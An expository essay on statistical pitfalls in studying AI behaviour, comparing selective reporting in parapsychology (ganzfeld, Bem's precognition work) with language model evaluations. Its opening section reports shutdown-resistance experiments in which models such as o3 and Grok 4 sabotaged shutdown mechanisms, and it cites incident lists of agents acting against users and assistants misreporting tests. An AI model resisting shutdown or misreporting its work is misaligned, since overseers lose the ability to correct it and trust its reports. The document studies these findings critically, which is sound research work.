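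### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, produced one of the best-known examples. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, since the models couldn't finish the problems if the computer shut down. The team then told models to allow shutdown even if they hadn't finished the task, and OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs.

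Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and here is how to comply | 100% |
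| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 93% in the first row is Gemini's rate of non-compliance, not its rate of sabotage. The researchers counted any response except an immediate request for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown, as non-compliance, including attempts to submit answers early. In some runs Gemini did nothing because it misinterpreted the instructions as requiring inaction. The third version clarified both this point and the question of priority, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs, which puts the upper bound on their rate of resistance at about 0.6%.

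Palisade's later study covered thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The two accounts may describe different placements of the instruction, since Palisade had earlier found that moving it to the system prompt increased resistance. Palisade thinks neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour can fully explain the resistance.

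The transcripts establish that some models disabled a shutdown mechanism after being told to allow shutdown. The repeated runs show that this was common in Palisade's set-up and depended heavily on the wording. Neither establishes that the models have a drive to survive, or how often models would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Google DeepMind's researchers don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but they think this set-up is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

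A commenter under their post argued that blaming ambiguous instructions misses the main concern. If a model works out that shutdown would stop it finishing a task, and acts on that, it shows the reasoning that safety researchers fear, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. A clear instruction overrides that reasoning only in situations somebody anticipated. Google DeepMind's team agrees that unclear instructions could lead an agent to cause harm, but classes this as a risk of accidents. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what the behaviour implies for future models, which more runs of the same experiment can't settle.

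### Publishing cases with their counts

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) lead with single transcripts in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, but follow much of the advice from Summerfield and colleagues. They present each one as an early warning, run the same scenario 20 times on each model, give Wilson intervals and publish all the transcripts. They also disclose that they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. They say 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but can't rank the models.

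Collections of cases need a similar account of their sources. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, drawn from METR's own tests, public documents and confidential company reports. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. But an incident with erased logs would be much less likely to reach the list, and METR can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

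## How many results go unreported

Readers of a research paper can't count the runs it left out, just as METR can't count the incidents missing from its list. A published difference between two prompts is good evidence if the team made only one comparison, but it may be luck if the team made 50 and published the best.

People who want to measure distributions tend to say that readers can pool many studies and calculate how many unreported failures would overturn the combined result, while those who want plans registered in advance think only a list of everything the researchers tried is enough. Exact repeatability doesn't help settle this, because anyone can regenerate a lucky run. Parapsychologists and their critics had the same disagreement for decades, mostly about one telepathy experiment.

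### The ganzfeld experiments

"Ganzfeld" is German for "whole field" and refers to a featureless view. The experimenter seats a "receiver" in a reclining chair, tapes half a ping-pong ball over each eye, shines a red light on the balls and plays white noise through headphones. In another room, a "sender" concentrates on a randomly chosen picture or video clip, the target. The receiver describes whatever comes to mind for about half an hour, then sees the target and three decoys and rates how well each one matches that description. If the target gets the highest rating, the session is a hit, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Parapsychologists hoped that telepathy was a weak signal that people would notice once ordinary sights and sounds were gone.

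In 1985 Ray Hyman, a psychologist and critic of parapsychology, published a review of 42 ganzfeld studies from 1974 to 1981. Charles Honorton, a parapsychologist who had run several of them, counted 55% as successes. Hyman counted each study's conditions separately and found 25 successes out of 80, or 31%. He thought chance could produce about that many, since researchers had often tried several measures and tests. He also suspected that some failures had never been reported.

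Hyman was particularly suspicious of very small studies. A researcher might run a few exploratory sessions, forget them if nothing happened, and call them a study if they went well. Eight of the 42 studies had fewer than 20 sessions, and six of the eight were significant. That is too many even if telepathy exists, because with a true hit rate of 33%, a study of 28 sessions would reach significance only about 18% of the time, and smaller studies would do no better. Honorton disputed Hyman's statistics but agreed that there was a cluster of small, significant studies.

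Honorton replied by applying one measure, the number of hits, to all 28 studies that had reported it, regardless of which measure each study had originally used. *Does Psi Exist?* (Bem and Honorton, 1994) reports that the hit rate was equivalent to 35% with four choices, and that 12 of the 28 studies were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce one or two. Two laboratories had run half the studies, but the results from the other eight laboratories were still significant on their own.

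To combine the studies, Honorton used Stouffer's method. Each study gets a z score, which is the number of standard errors by which its result exceeds chance. The combined score for k studies is

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

Honorton's 28 studies had a combined Z of 6.60. If these were all the studies, chance alone would produce a Z at least that high about twice in 100 billion tries.

### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

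The psychologist Robert Rosenthal had proposed a way to deal with that "if" in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979). In the worst case, he wrote, journals contain the 5% of studies that reached significance by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. Although we can't count the studies in the drawers, we can calculate how many null results it would take to make a published result no longer significant.

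Call the sum of the published z scores S, and add X hidden studies whose z scores average zero. The sum stays at S, but the divisor grows to √(k + X). The combined result stops being significant when Z falls to 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold. Setting S/√(k + X) equal to 1.645 and solving for X gives

X = S²/2.706 − k

where 2.706 is the square of 1.645. For Honorton's data, S is 6.60 × √28, or 34.9, and its square is about 1,220. Dividing by 2.706 gives 451, and subtracting the 28 published studies leaves 423. There would have to be 15 hidden studies for every published one. The typical study had 28 sessions of more than an hour each, so a single laboratory would have needed about six years of full-time work to fill the drawer. Hyman accepted that this hadn't happened.

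### Why hidden studies don't average zero

The weak point is the assumption that hidden studies have an average z score of zero. Scargle (1999) points out in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* that if researchers hide studies because they failed, the average z score of those studies must be negative.

In Scargle's example, 1,000 teams study an effect that doesn't exist. The 50 luckiest get significant results and publish them, with an average z score of 2.06. The z scores of all 1,000 studies average zero, so the 950 unpublished ones must average about −0.11. By Rosenthal's formula, it would take about 78 unpublished studies for each published one to cancel the result. There are only 19, even though the published effect is entirely due to chance.

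The same correction greatly reduces Honorton's figure. The Skeptic's Dictionary, a reference work critical of the paranormal, cites a 2001 analysis by Stokes that puts it at only 62 hidden studies. The table shows how the number depends on the results assumed for the hidden studies, using Honorton's 28 studies and the same threshold of 1.645.

| Average z score of hidden studies | Hidden studies needed | For each published study |
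|---|---|---|
| 0 (Rosenthal's assumption) | 423 | 15 |
| −0.11 (Scargle's example) | 131 | 4.7 |
| −0.31 | 62 | 2.2 |
| −1.25 (mirror image of the published average) | 19 | 0.7 |

A reader who doesn't know what the unreported studies found therefore can't tell whether 19 of them would be enough or 423 would be needed.

Asking researchers about their unreported studies is more informative. In 1980 Susan Blackmore, then a parapsychologist, surveyed her colleagues and found 32 unreported ganzfeld studies. Researchers had never finished 12 of them, and one was impossible to analyse. Of the remaining 19, seven (37%) were significant, close to the 43% in Honorton's published set. So there were few unreported studies, and they included successes as well as failures. The survey could have missed studies by people who didn't answer, as well as trial sessions that nobody thought of as a study. The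 12 unfinished studies are also a concern if researchers gave up on them because the early sessions went badly. Still, the survey is much better evidence against a large number of unreported studies than the figure of 423.

### The joint communiqué and the automated studies

Hyman and Honorton were preparing another round of argument in 1986 when they decided to write a paper together, a joint communiqué that the Journal of Parapsychology (2018) later reprinted. They agreed that neither selective reporting nor multiple tests could reasonably explain the overall result, but still disagreed about whether it was evidence for psi. They left the question to be settled by future experiments, run by a wider range of investigators under stricter rules. Under these rules, researchers would declare before starting whether a study was a pilot or a confirmatory test, report failures as well as successes,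 and publish a table with a row for every session.

Honorton's laboratory was already running studies that met these rules. A computer chose the target and played it to the sender, and the experimenter with the receiver didn't know what it was. Over six and a half years the laboratory completed 354 sessions in 11 studies. Bem and Honorton say these were all the sessions it ran, including three pilots and a few demonstrations for television crews. They left out one study that might have benefited from the receivers' preferences for certain clips. The others had 106 hits in 329 sessions, or 32%, with a z score of 2.89. A 95% interval runs from about 27% to 37%. (They print 30% to 35%, which doesn't match the interval they give on another scale.)

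If the account is complete, selective reporting within the laboratory can't explain the result, but other explanations remain. Hyman noticed that clips used as the target only once had a hit rate of 25%, while those used six times or more had a rate of 52%. He suggested that repeated playing had worn the tape and made the target look different from the decoys. Complete records also don't rule out selection between laboratories. If ten laboratories each publish everything, the luckiest one will still attract the most attention.

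### Milton and Wiseman's thirty studies

Milton and Wiseman's *Does Psi Exist?* (1999) combined 30 ganzfeld studies, with 1,198 sessions in all, that other researchers in seven laboratories had begun since the communiqué. Stouffer's method gave a combined Z of 0.70, which chance alone would equal or exceed 24% of the time. That method gives a study of four sessions as much weight as one of 100, but weighting by sample size raises Z only to 0.94. Milton and Wiseman didn't look for unpublished studies. If the missing ones were mostly failures, including them would have lowered Z.

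These 30 studies also make a good test of the fail-safe number, because Milton and Wiseman list every z score. Six studies were significantly above chance. If the laboratories had published only those six, the combined Z would have been 4.48, and by Rosenthal's formula it would have taken about 38 hidden studies to make that result nonsignificant. The other 24 studies, whose z scores averaged −0.30, were enough to bring Z down to 0.70, and 13 studies with that average would have been enough to make it nonsignificant. The same average is almost exactly what unreported studies would need to have for Stokes's figure of 62 to be right.

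Supporters of psi didn't accept the null result as final. In 2001 Bem and two colleagues added studies published after Milton and Wiseman's deadline and got a Z of 2.59. Storm and colleagues (2010) analysed 29 studies from 1997 to 2008 and found 483 hits in 1,498 sessions, or 32.2%. Critics replied that Storm's team had omitted failed replications. Another review, of 79 studies from 1974 to 1996, also favoured psi, but Milton and Wiseman objected that it put the flawed early studies back in.

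Pooley (2024), in *Optimising methodological practices within psychology*, compared such reviews and found that the choice of studies influences their conclusions. Leaving a published failure out of a review affects the total in much the same way as never publishing it. After forty years the two sides still hadn't agreed on which studies to count, even though each session takes an hour and most of the researchers know one another.

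### What newer corrections can do

Newer statistical methods try to estimate what an effect would be if every study were reported. They have mostly replaced the older approach of asking how many unreported studies would cancel a result.

One group of methods compares small studies with large ones. Without selective reporting, the results of small studies should scatter widely but evenly around those of large ones. If small failures are missing, the remaining small studies will mostly show larger effects. A method called trim and fill corrects for this by adding imaginary studies that mirror the unbalanced ones, as it would probably do for Hyman's cluster of small successes. But small studies can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons, perhaps because the researchers took more care with each session. And if every team uses a similar number of runs, as language model teams may well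 do, the studies will differ too little in size for the method to be much use.

Selection models instead assume a rule for how the chance of publication depends on the result, then estimate the effect and the rule together. They need many studies, and their estimates depend on the assumed form of the rule. Scargle regards the real rule as unknowable because it combines the decisions of authors, referees and editors. In Scargle's example, there are 19 hidden studies per published one. An early formula of this kind, by Iyengar and Greenhouse, gives about 11, which is too low but closer than Rosenthal's 78.

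A third method, the p-curve, uses only the significant results. If there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so half of those below .05 should also be below .025. A real effect makes very small p-values more common. Readers can therefore check whether chance alone could explain a set of significant findings, without knowing how many nonsignificant results went unreported.

P-curve analysis works if each researcher makes one attempt and hides it when it fails, but not if researchers make many attempts and publish the best. If there is no effect and every team reports the smallest p-value from 20 independent tries, 62% of the reported p-values below .05 will be below .025. With 100 tries per team, the share rises to 93%, and the p-curve will look like strong evidence of an effect.

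None of these methods can detect a worn videotape or a prompt that hints at the desired answer. They also can't recover any particular missing result, so a reader can't use them to find out whether one published comparison was the best of 50.

### A file drawer inside one project

The 423 unreported studies in Honorton's calculation, at 28 sessions each, would have taken about 11,800 hours. A researcher who sends 11,800 requests to a language model, ten at a time, and waits five seconds for each reply will finish in under two hours. The argument that convinced Hyman, that nobody could have done so much work in secret, therefore doesn't apply to studies of language models.

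Twenty independent comparisons with no true effect, each tested at the 5% level, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. In parapsychology, that many comparisons would usually come from several laboratories, and colleagues would hear about some of the failures. With a language model, one person can run all 20 in a day, and may think of the first 19 as drafts of the prompt rather than as studies.

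Discarding runs within a single comparison also distorts rates. Suppose an assistant gives false reports in 6% of runs, and a researcher makes ten batches of 20 runs while adjusting the scoring script. If the researcher reports only the batch with the highest rate, that rate has a 71% chance of being 15% or more. A confidence interval calculated from those 20 runs accounts for chance variation within a batch, but not for the researcher having picked the highest of ten.

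The best-documented example in language model research comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by showing people two anonymous replies and asking which they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each receive one noisy score, the highest will be about two standard errors too high on average. New votes on the chosen version would remove that gain because it came from chance. They wouldn't remove a real improvement at pleasing voters, which may or may not make the model better at anything else.

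The leaderboard's operator had records of the private tests, so somebody could count them. A team that studies deception on its own account leaves no such records. Some teams, such as Lynch and colleagues, disclose that they searched for their results. But nobody seems to have surveyed language model researchers the way Blackmore surveyed parapsychologists, so the number of discarded comparisons behind a typical published one is unknown. Such a survey would be easy to run, and researchers could answer from their billing records instead of from memory.

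Unreported results don't undermine an existence claim, but they do undermine the other kinds of claim. If a paper reports one comparison with a p-value of .03 and doesn't say what else the team tried, the reader has fairly weak evidence that the difference is real. This objection doesn't apply to a gap as large as Vaid's, from 4% to 94%.

### Logging every run

The most direct remedy is to record every run. The program that sends requests to the model can log each one with the time, the reply and the details needed to repeat the run. The team later adds the score and, if it excluded the run, the reason. Storage is not an obstacle, since ten thousand replies of 5,000 characters each take up about 50 megabytes.

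Logging has to start with the first draft of the prompt, because a log that starts after the pilot leaves out the runs in which the researcher was choosing what to study. Numbering the log's lines and publishing a cryptographic hash of it every day would make later deletions easy to detect.

A log only records the requests that pass through it, so someone who wants to cheat can run pilot tests on a second account or on a private copy of an open model. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so a journal could ask for the usage total and compare it with the log, which would catch the least careful cheats. Logs are mainly useful to honest researchers, few of whom could remember days later how many wordings they had tried.

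A team may be unable to release transcripts that contain private data or dangerous instructions, but it can still release counts. Suppose a team compares two versions of an assistant on 20 prompts and finds one significant difference at the .05 level. Luck alone produces one on average, so the finding deserves little confidence. If five of the 20 are significant, the chance of getting that many by luck is about 1 in 400, so reporting the count strengthens the case. Readers can also use the count to apply a stricter threshold. The usual correction for 20 tests, which Hyman and Honorton recommended in 1986, divides .05 by 20 and requires a p-value below .0025. This is too strict when the tests overlap heavily, as with 20 paraphrases of one prompt, but readers can still see what to correct for.

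To count unreported results, a team has to decide what counts as a try. A full batch that the team dropped because "the prompt was confusing" should count, but a run that crashed because of a typo probably shouldn't. The communiqué has a sensible rule, which is that the team labels each batch as a pilot or a test before running it and reports the number of each. If a pilot goes well, it still counts as a pilot, and the team makes new runs to test what it suggested.

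### Publishing failures

Researchers also need somewhere to publish failed studies. J. B. Rhine, who founded the *Journal of Parapsychology*, mostly refused to print them. In a history of the journal, John Palmer recounts that in 1950 Rhine defended rejecting chance results unless they came with a new method or an illuminating observation. In 1975 Rhine also argued that a failed study has no bearing on an independent successful one. John Beloff and two colleagues replied that the success may have been luck, and that failed replications would reveal this. They also thought the policy would encourage fraud, because a cheat would have no reason to fear a published failure to replicate the result. Rhine offered to print abstracts of the failed studies and mail full copies to anyone who asked.

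The Parapsychological Association sided with the critics and adopted a policy against selective reporting in 1975. Researchers seem to have taken some notice, since 16 of Honorton's 28 ganzfeld studies were reported even though their results were not significant. But Blackmore still found 19 finished studies that nobody had written up, and even the Koestler registry is missing some results.

A team can produce dozens of failed prompts in a day, too many to write a paper about each. A public table with one row per comparison would be enough, listing the claim, the model version, the prompts, the number of runs, the two rates and a link to the log. Each row should take minutes to fill in. The table should accept successes on the same terms as failures, because a record of failures alone would also be biased.

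Hyman and Honorton ended their communiqué with a proposal that they considered impractical. A neutral agency would choose the investigators, designs and period in advance, and reviewers would then analyse every study in the series. No result could disappear, because everyone would know which studies to expect. For the ganzfeld, this would have required thousands of hours of sessions and a willing sponsor. With language models, ten laboratories could each run an agreed comparison 750 times in a day, and if one didn't report its results, the other nine would know which one it was.

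## How much freedom the analyst has

A team chooses how to score the transcripts, which ones to exclude, which groups to compare and when to stop sampling. If it makes these choices after seeing the results, it can find an effect in pure noise, even if readers can see a complete log of its runs.

Parapsychologists were arguing about this by the 1970s. Wiseman and colleagues cite a 1977 discussion by Wiklund of the effects of after-the-fact analysis. In card-guessing experiments, Rhine also counted shortages of hits and matches with later cards. Suppose an analyst checks guesses against the intended card and the next two, and accepts either a surplus or a shortage of hits, with a 5% risk of a false positive in each direction for each card. Random guesses will then produce a "significant" result about 27% of the time.

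Collecting more guesses doesn't reduce this risk, which is about 27% after either 500 guesses or five million. As the number of guesses grows, chance surpluses become smaller as a percentage of the total, but so does the surplus that counts as significant.

### Bem's nine experiments

The best-known modern case is *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), which reports nine experiments on precognition with more than 1,000 participants. In the first, 100 Cornell students each completed 36 trials. In each trial, they saw two curtains on a screen and clicked on the one they felt had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its side only after the click, so a student who couldn't sense the future should have been right half the time. Some of the pictures were erotic, and Bem's main hypothesis was that students would find those more than half the time.

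In Bem's experiment, students found the erotic pictures 53.1% of the time (p = .01) and the others 49.8% of the time. With 1,560 erotic trials, that is fewer than 50 hits above chance. Bem also ran three simulated experiments in which a random-number generator took the students' place, and these scored 49.5%, 50.4% and 49.5%. The simulations work like a null test and make a fault in the random numbers an unlikely explanation for the students' result.

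Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, with an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations. Stouffer's method gave a combined Z of 6.66, which chance alone would produce about once in 75 billion tries. *Feeling the future*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists eight later attempts to repeat the work, of which seven failed and one had mixed results.

Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, argued that Bem had presented exploration as confirmation. His first experiment used five kinds of picture (erotic, romantic, positive, neutral and negative), and students found only the erotic ones more often than chance predicts. If they had instead found the positive pictures too often, or the negative ones too rarely, Bem might have offered an explanation for that result. With five kinds of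 picture and two directions, the probability of at least one such result by chance is about 41%. Bem had reasons to expect an effect for erotic pictures, since earlier studies had reported bodily reactions to them before they appeared. But without a dated plan, readers can't tell how firmly he had settled on that prediction.

In the fifth experiment, students chose between two similar pictures, and the computer then picked one at random and flashed it repeatedly. Bem reported that, among unpleasant pictures, women preferred the future target significantly more often than chance (53.6%) and men did not (52.4%). The difference between the sexes was far from significant (p = .70). Wagenmakers and colleagues asked why he had tested the sexes separately, since he had written that earlier work showed no consistent difference. Bem used the result to choose stronger pictures for men in later experiments,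 so chance variation in the first data set may have shaped their design.

Bem once reported a result as unexpected and then tested it in a new experiment. Students had preferred a neutral picture only 46.8% of the time when the computer later flashed it ten times (p = .04). Bem suggested that the future repetition had made the picture boring in advance, and he designed his seventh experiment to test this. It had 200 participants and gave p = .096, and was the only one of his nine experiments that did not reach statistical significance.

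Wagenmakers and colleagues accept exploration. They quote Bem's advice to fellow psychologists to go on a "fishing expedition" in their data, and agree that this can lead to new ideas. But they want researchers to say when they have done it, and to test any findings on new data.

### Two Bayesian answers from the same data

Wagenmakers and colleagues also objected to p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if precognition didn't exist but not how surprising they would be if it did. A Bayes factor compares the two:

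Bayes factor = P(data if precognition exists) / P(data if it doesn't)

Multiplying the Bayes factor by the odds someone gave precognition beforehand gives the odds they should hold afterwards. For the first experiment, the Bayes factor was only 1.64, even though the p-value was .01. Of ten key tests, one provided substantial evidence for precognition (conventionally, a factor above 3), three provided substantial evidence against it, and six fell in between.

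To calculate the numerator of a Bayes factor, an analyst has to say how large the effect might be if it exists. Wagenmakers and colleagues used a default distribution that gives a 57% probability to effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011), in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, called this wildly unrealistic because effects in psychology are usually between 0.2 and 0.3. When they instead gave a 90% probability to effects of 0.5 or less, the combined Bayes factor for all nine experiments rose from 0.632, slightly against precognition, to 13,669 in its favour.

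In *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers and colleagues answered that their sceptical conclusions had survived a robustness analysis. Bem and colleagues had already objected that this analysis tried only similarly wide ranges of effect size. Bem and colleagues seem right about this, since nobody expected precognition to be a large effect. But they calculated their Bayes factor of 13,669 from the nine results as reported. If Bem chose some of the comparisons because they looked good, the Bayes factors are inflated along with the p-values.

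Bem and colleagues gave a more relevant reply to the charge of exploration: four of the nine experiments repeated others in the set. A repeat fixes the main prediction in advance but leaves some freedom in the details. The repeat of the fifth experiment, for example, used new pictures for men and added a prediction about erotic pictures.

Even a sound Bayes factor of 13,669 wouldn't have convinced Wagenmakers and colleagues, who for illustration put the prior probability of precognition at 10⁻²⁰. They calculated that a roulette player who foresaw the colour 53.1% of the time, starting with €100 and betting €10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. They doubted that anyone can do this, because casinos stay in business. No such argument applies to a claim that a coding assistant sometimes misreports its tests, so sceptics of a language model finding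 have to rely on faults in the study itself.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Bem set a minimum of 100 participants per experiment to give 80% power for an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, but the actual numbers ranged from 50 to 200. In the second experiment, he changed the procedure for the last 50 of 150 sessions, found no significant difference between the two sets of sessions, and pooled them.

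None of this shows that Bem decided when to stop by watching the results, but a minimum sample size doesn't rule it out. A researcher who tests after 100 participants and adds 50 more only if the result isn't significant raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 7%. This is called optional stopping, and it is much easier with a language model because a team can test after every batch of runs. The table shows what happens when a team compares two equally honest versions of an assistant, tests after each of several equal batches, and stops as soon as p falls below .05.

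| Number of tests | Risk of a false alarm | Threshold per test that keeps the risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | .05 |
| 2 | 8% | .029 |
| 5 | 14% | .016 |
| 10 | 19% | .011 |
| 20 | 25% | .0075 |

A team willing to keep sampling forever and test after every batch is certain to reach significance eventually, even if there is no real effect. Collecting more data doesn't prevent this false positive, because each new batch gives the team another chance to reach the significance threshold.

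Researchers who run clinical trials need to stop early if a treatment is clearly helping or harming patients, so statisticians have developed safe ways to do it. In the Pocock method, the team fixes the number of tests in advance and uses the stricter threshold in the last column for every test. Detecting a drop in false reports from 6% to 3% takes about 750 runs of each version with a single test and up to about 920 with five planned tests, though the team will often stop well before that if the difference is real. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it over time. With five tests, the threshold rises from about .000005 at the first to .041 at the last, and the maximum number of runs is only about 3% higher than with a single test.

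A team can also avoid fixing the number of tests by using a Bayes factor. If there is no effect, the Bayes factor behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and plays only fair games. The gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching €20, however long they play. A team that stops when the Bayes factor reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, no matter how often it checks. This guarantee holds only if the team chooses its range of possible effects beforehand and the no-effect hypothesis predicts an exact probability, such as the 50% for Bem's curtains. A team comparing two versions of an assistant can meet the second condition by running them in pairs on the same prompts and counting only the pairs in which exactly one version gives a false report. If the two versions are equally likely to give a false report on each prompt, each has a 50% chance of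 being the one that gave it.

### One anchoring test, 2,430 ways

Sequential methods control only the choice of when to stop, but an experiment on a language model involves many other choices. Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen (the anchor). Psychologists measure anchoring with an index. If raising the anchor by 100 raises the average estimate by 40, the index is 0.4. An index of 0 means no anchoring, and a negative index means estimates move away from the anchor. Human studies usually find an index between 0.3 and 0.6.

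Vaccaro tested every combination of the following choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | Human-like persona, incentive, or none |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low |
| How the anchor appears | In a comparison, embedded in the text, or as an incidental detail |
| Question | Five different estimates |
| Outliers | Kept or removed |

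The analyst's choices give 2,430 specifications. Their results range from reversed anchoring, through no anchoring, to values above 1.0, where the estimate moves further than the anchor did. A researcher could defend any of these specifications, and so could report that language models anchor like people, don't anchor, or anchor in reverse.

Some of this spread must be noise, and Vaccaro doesn't say how many replies each index is based on. Among 2,430 noisy estimates of the same number, the highest will usually be more than three standard errors too high and the lowest more than three too low. A null version of the test, with the anchors replaced by irrelevant numbers, would have shown how much spread to expect from chance. The nine models may also really differ, in which case the disagreement is a finding about models. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position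 on whether language models anchor, but the exercise does show that one specification can't answer that question.

### The best of eleven emotional cues

Published studies have reported the best specification as if it were typical. In 2023 Li and colleagues reported a relative improvement in performance of 115% from EmotionPrompt, which adds an emotional cue such as "This is very important to my career" to a question. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, found that this figure relied on the best-performing of 11 cues. When they averaged all 11 from the published results, the improvement was 4.42% on the BIG-Bench tasks and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. In their own test on newer models, they found a gain of 1%, which wasn't significant.

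As with Meta's 27 private versions, picking the best of 11 cues produces a gain even if all of them are useless. With independent standard errors of 3 points, that gain would be about 4.8 points. Reporting relative improvement makes such gains look even larger when the starting score is low. For example, a rise from 4% to 8% of questions correct is a 100% relative improvement.

The average across cues isn't always the right number to report. Someone who wants better answers would use only the best cue, and one cue might really work better than the others. To find out, the team can choose the best cue on half of the questions and report its results on the other half, where a cue that did best only by chance will lose its advantage.

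### Conclusions that change with the labelling model

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, then run statistical tests on the labels. For example, a model might label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, so that a researcher can test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion.

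In one study, researchers gave 18 models 37 labelling tasks that already had human labels, using five to seven prompts per task. They then used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared each conclusion with the one from the human labels. The temperature was 0 throughout, so none of the disagreement came from deliberate random sampling.

| What a researcher could do by choosing the model and prompt | Share of hypotheses |
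|---|---|
| Find a significant difference where human labels showed none | 94.4% |
| Hide a difference that human labels showed | 98.1% |
| Reverse the direction of a difference | 68.3% |

When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a researcher could still create a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses and hide a true one for 68.1%.

Honest researchers would also often be wrong. With GPT-4o, then a leading model, 26% of tests where no difference existed showed one, and 36% of tests where a difference existed missed it or reversed it. Labels assigned at random produced false differences only 8% of the time, so the model's mistakes must follow a pattern that differs between the groups. For instance, if a model tends to label any sentence about tax as right-wing, and one party writes more about tax, the labels will show a difference in ideology that isn't there.

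More text makes this kind of error worse, because a larger sample makes a false difference more significant. Baumann and colleagues found that using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, although 100 labels are too few to detect many true differences. Adding the human labels to a full set of model labels without correction raised them to 30% to 40%. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label brought false positives down to the intended rate, but increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

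These error rates depend on treating the human labels as correct. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which made the labels more reliable. But a non-significant difference in human labels doesn't prove that no difference exists, so some of the "false" findings may be small effects that the human labels missed. This is most likely for hypotheses near the .05 threshold, where the false positive rate approached 70%. The largest models made fewer errors than the smallest, and models have improved since 2025, so the rates are probably lower now.

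The same problem arises when a judge model scores transcripts, because the judge is also labelling text. Suppose a new version of an assistant writes longer reports than the old one, and the judge tends to score longer reports as more honest even when they aren't. The new version will look more honest, and running it ten times as often will make the team more confident in that result without correcting the judge's error.

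### Reporting every reasonable analysis

One remedy is to run every reasonable analysis and report them all, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. A specification curve graphs the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. Readers can then see whether, say, every estimate below zero came from the same judge model.

The number of significant results on the curve is hard to interpret by itself, because many specifications use the same transcripts and tend to give similar results. A shuffling test accounts for this. The team randomly swaps the labels "old version" and "new version" among the transcripts for each prompt, recalculates the entire curve, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 40% of the real specifications are significant but only ten of the 1,000 shuffled data sets reach 40%, luck is a poor explanation for the real curve.

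Critics object that someone still has to choose which specifications to include. Bem's third experiment, which measured how quickly people judged pictures, is a small early example. He analysed the response times with two cut-offs for slow responses and two transformations, and all four combinations gave p-values below .01. None of the four used the untransformed times, and Wagenmakers and colleagues asked what those showed. Bem also counted how many people showed the effect, and this simpler measure was significant with one cut-off (p = .021) but not with the other (p = .111).

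The set of specifications also determines how much weight each choice gets. Suppose one prompt shows a difference of 10 points between two versions of an assistant and another shows none, for an average of 5. If the team adds eight paraphrases of the first prompt, the average rises to 9, although the team has learned almost nothing new. Some specifications also deserve more weight than others. If only one of ten judge models can recognise a false report, its result is more informative than the average of all ten.

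Vaccaro proposes preregistering the whole set of judges and scoring rules, along with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. Choosing the set still requires judgement, but readers can see the choice and dispute it. If the team also publishes its transcripts and code, a critic who thinks an important judge or scoring rule is missing can add it in an afternoon.

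### More runs of a selected prompt

A team with one favourable prompt may try to settle doubts by running it many more times. Suppose two versions of an assistant each give false reports in 20% of runs, averaged over all prompts. The true difference between them varies by prompt, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The team tries 20 prompts and publishes the one with the largest difference in the direction it expected. The average difference it will find is shown below.

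| Runs per version on each prompt | Published difference | True difference on that prompt | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.3 points | 3.4 points | ±7.8 |
| 2,000 | 6.1 points | 5.2 points | ±2.5 |
| 20,000 | 5.7 points | 5.6 points | ±0.8 |

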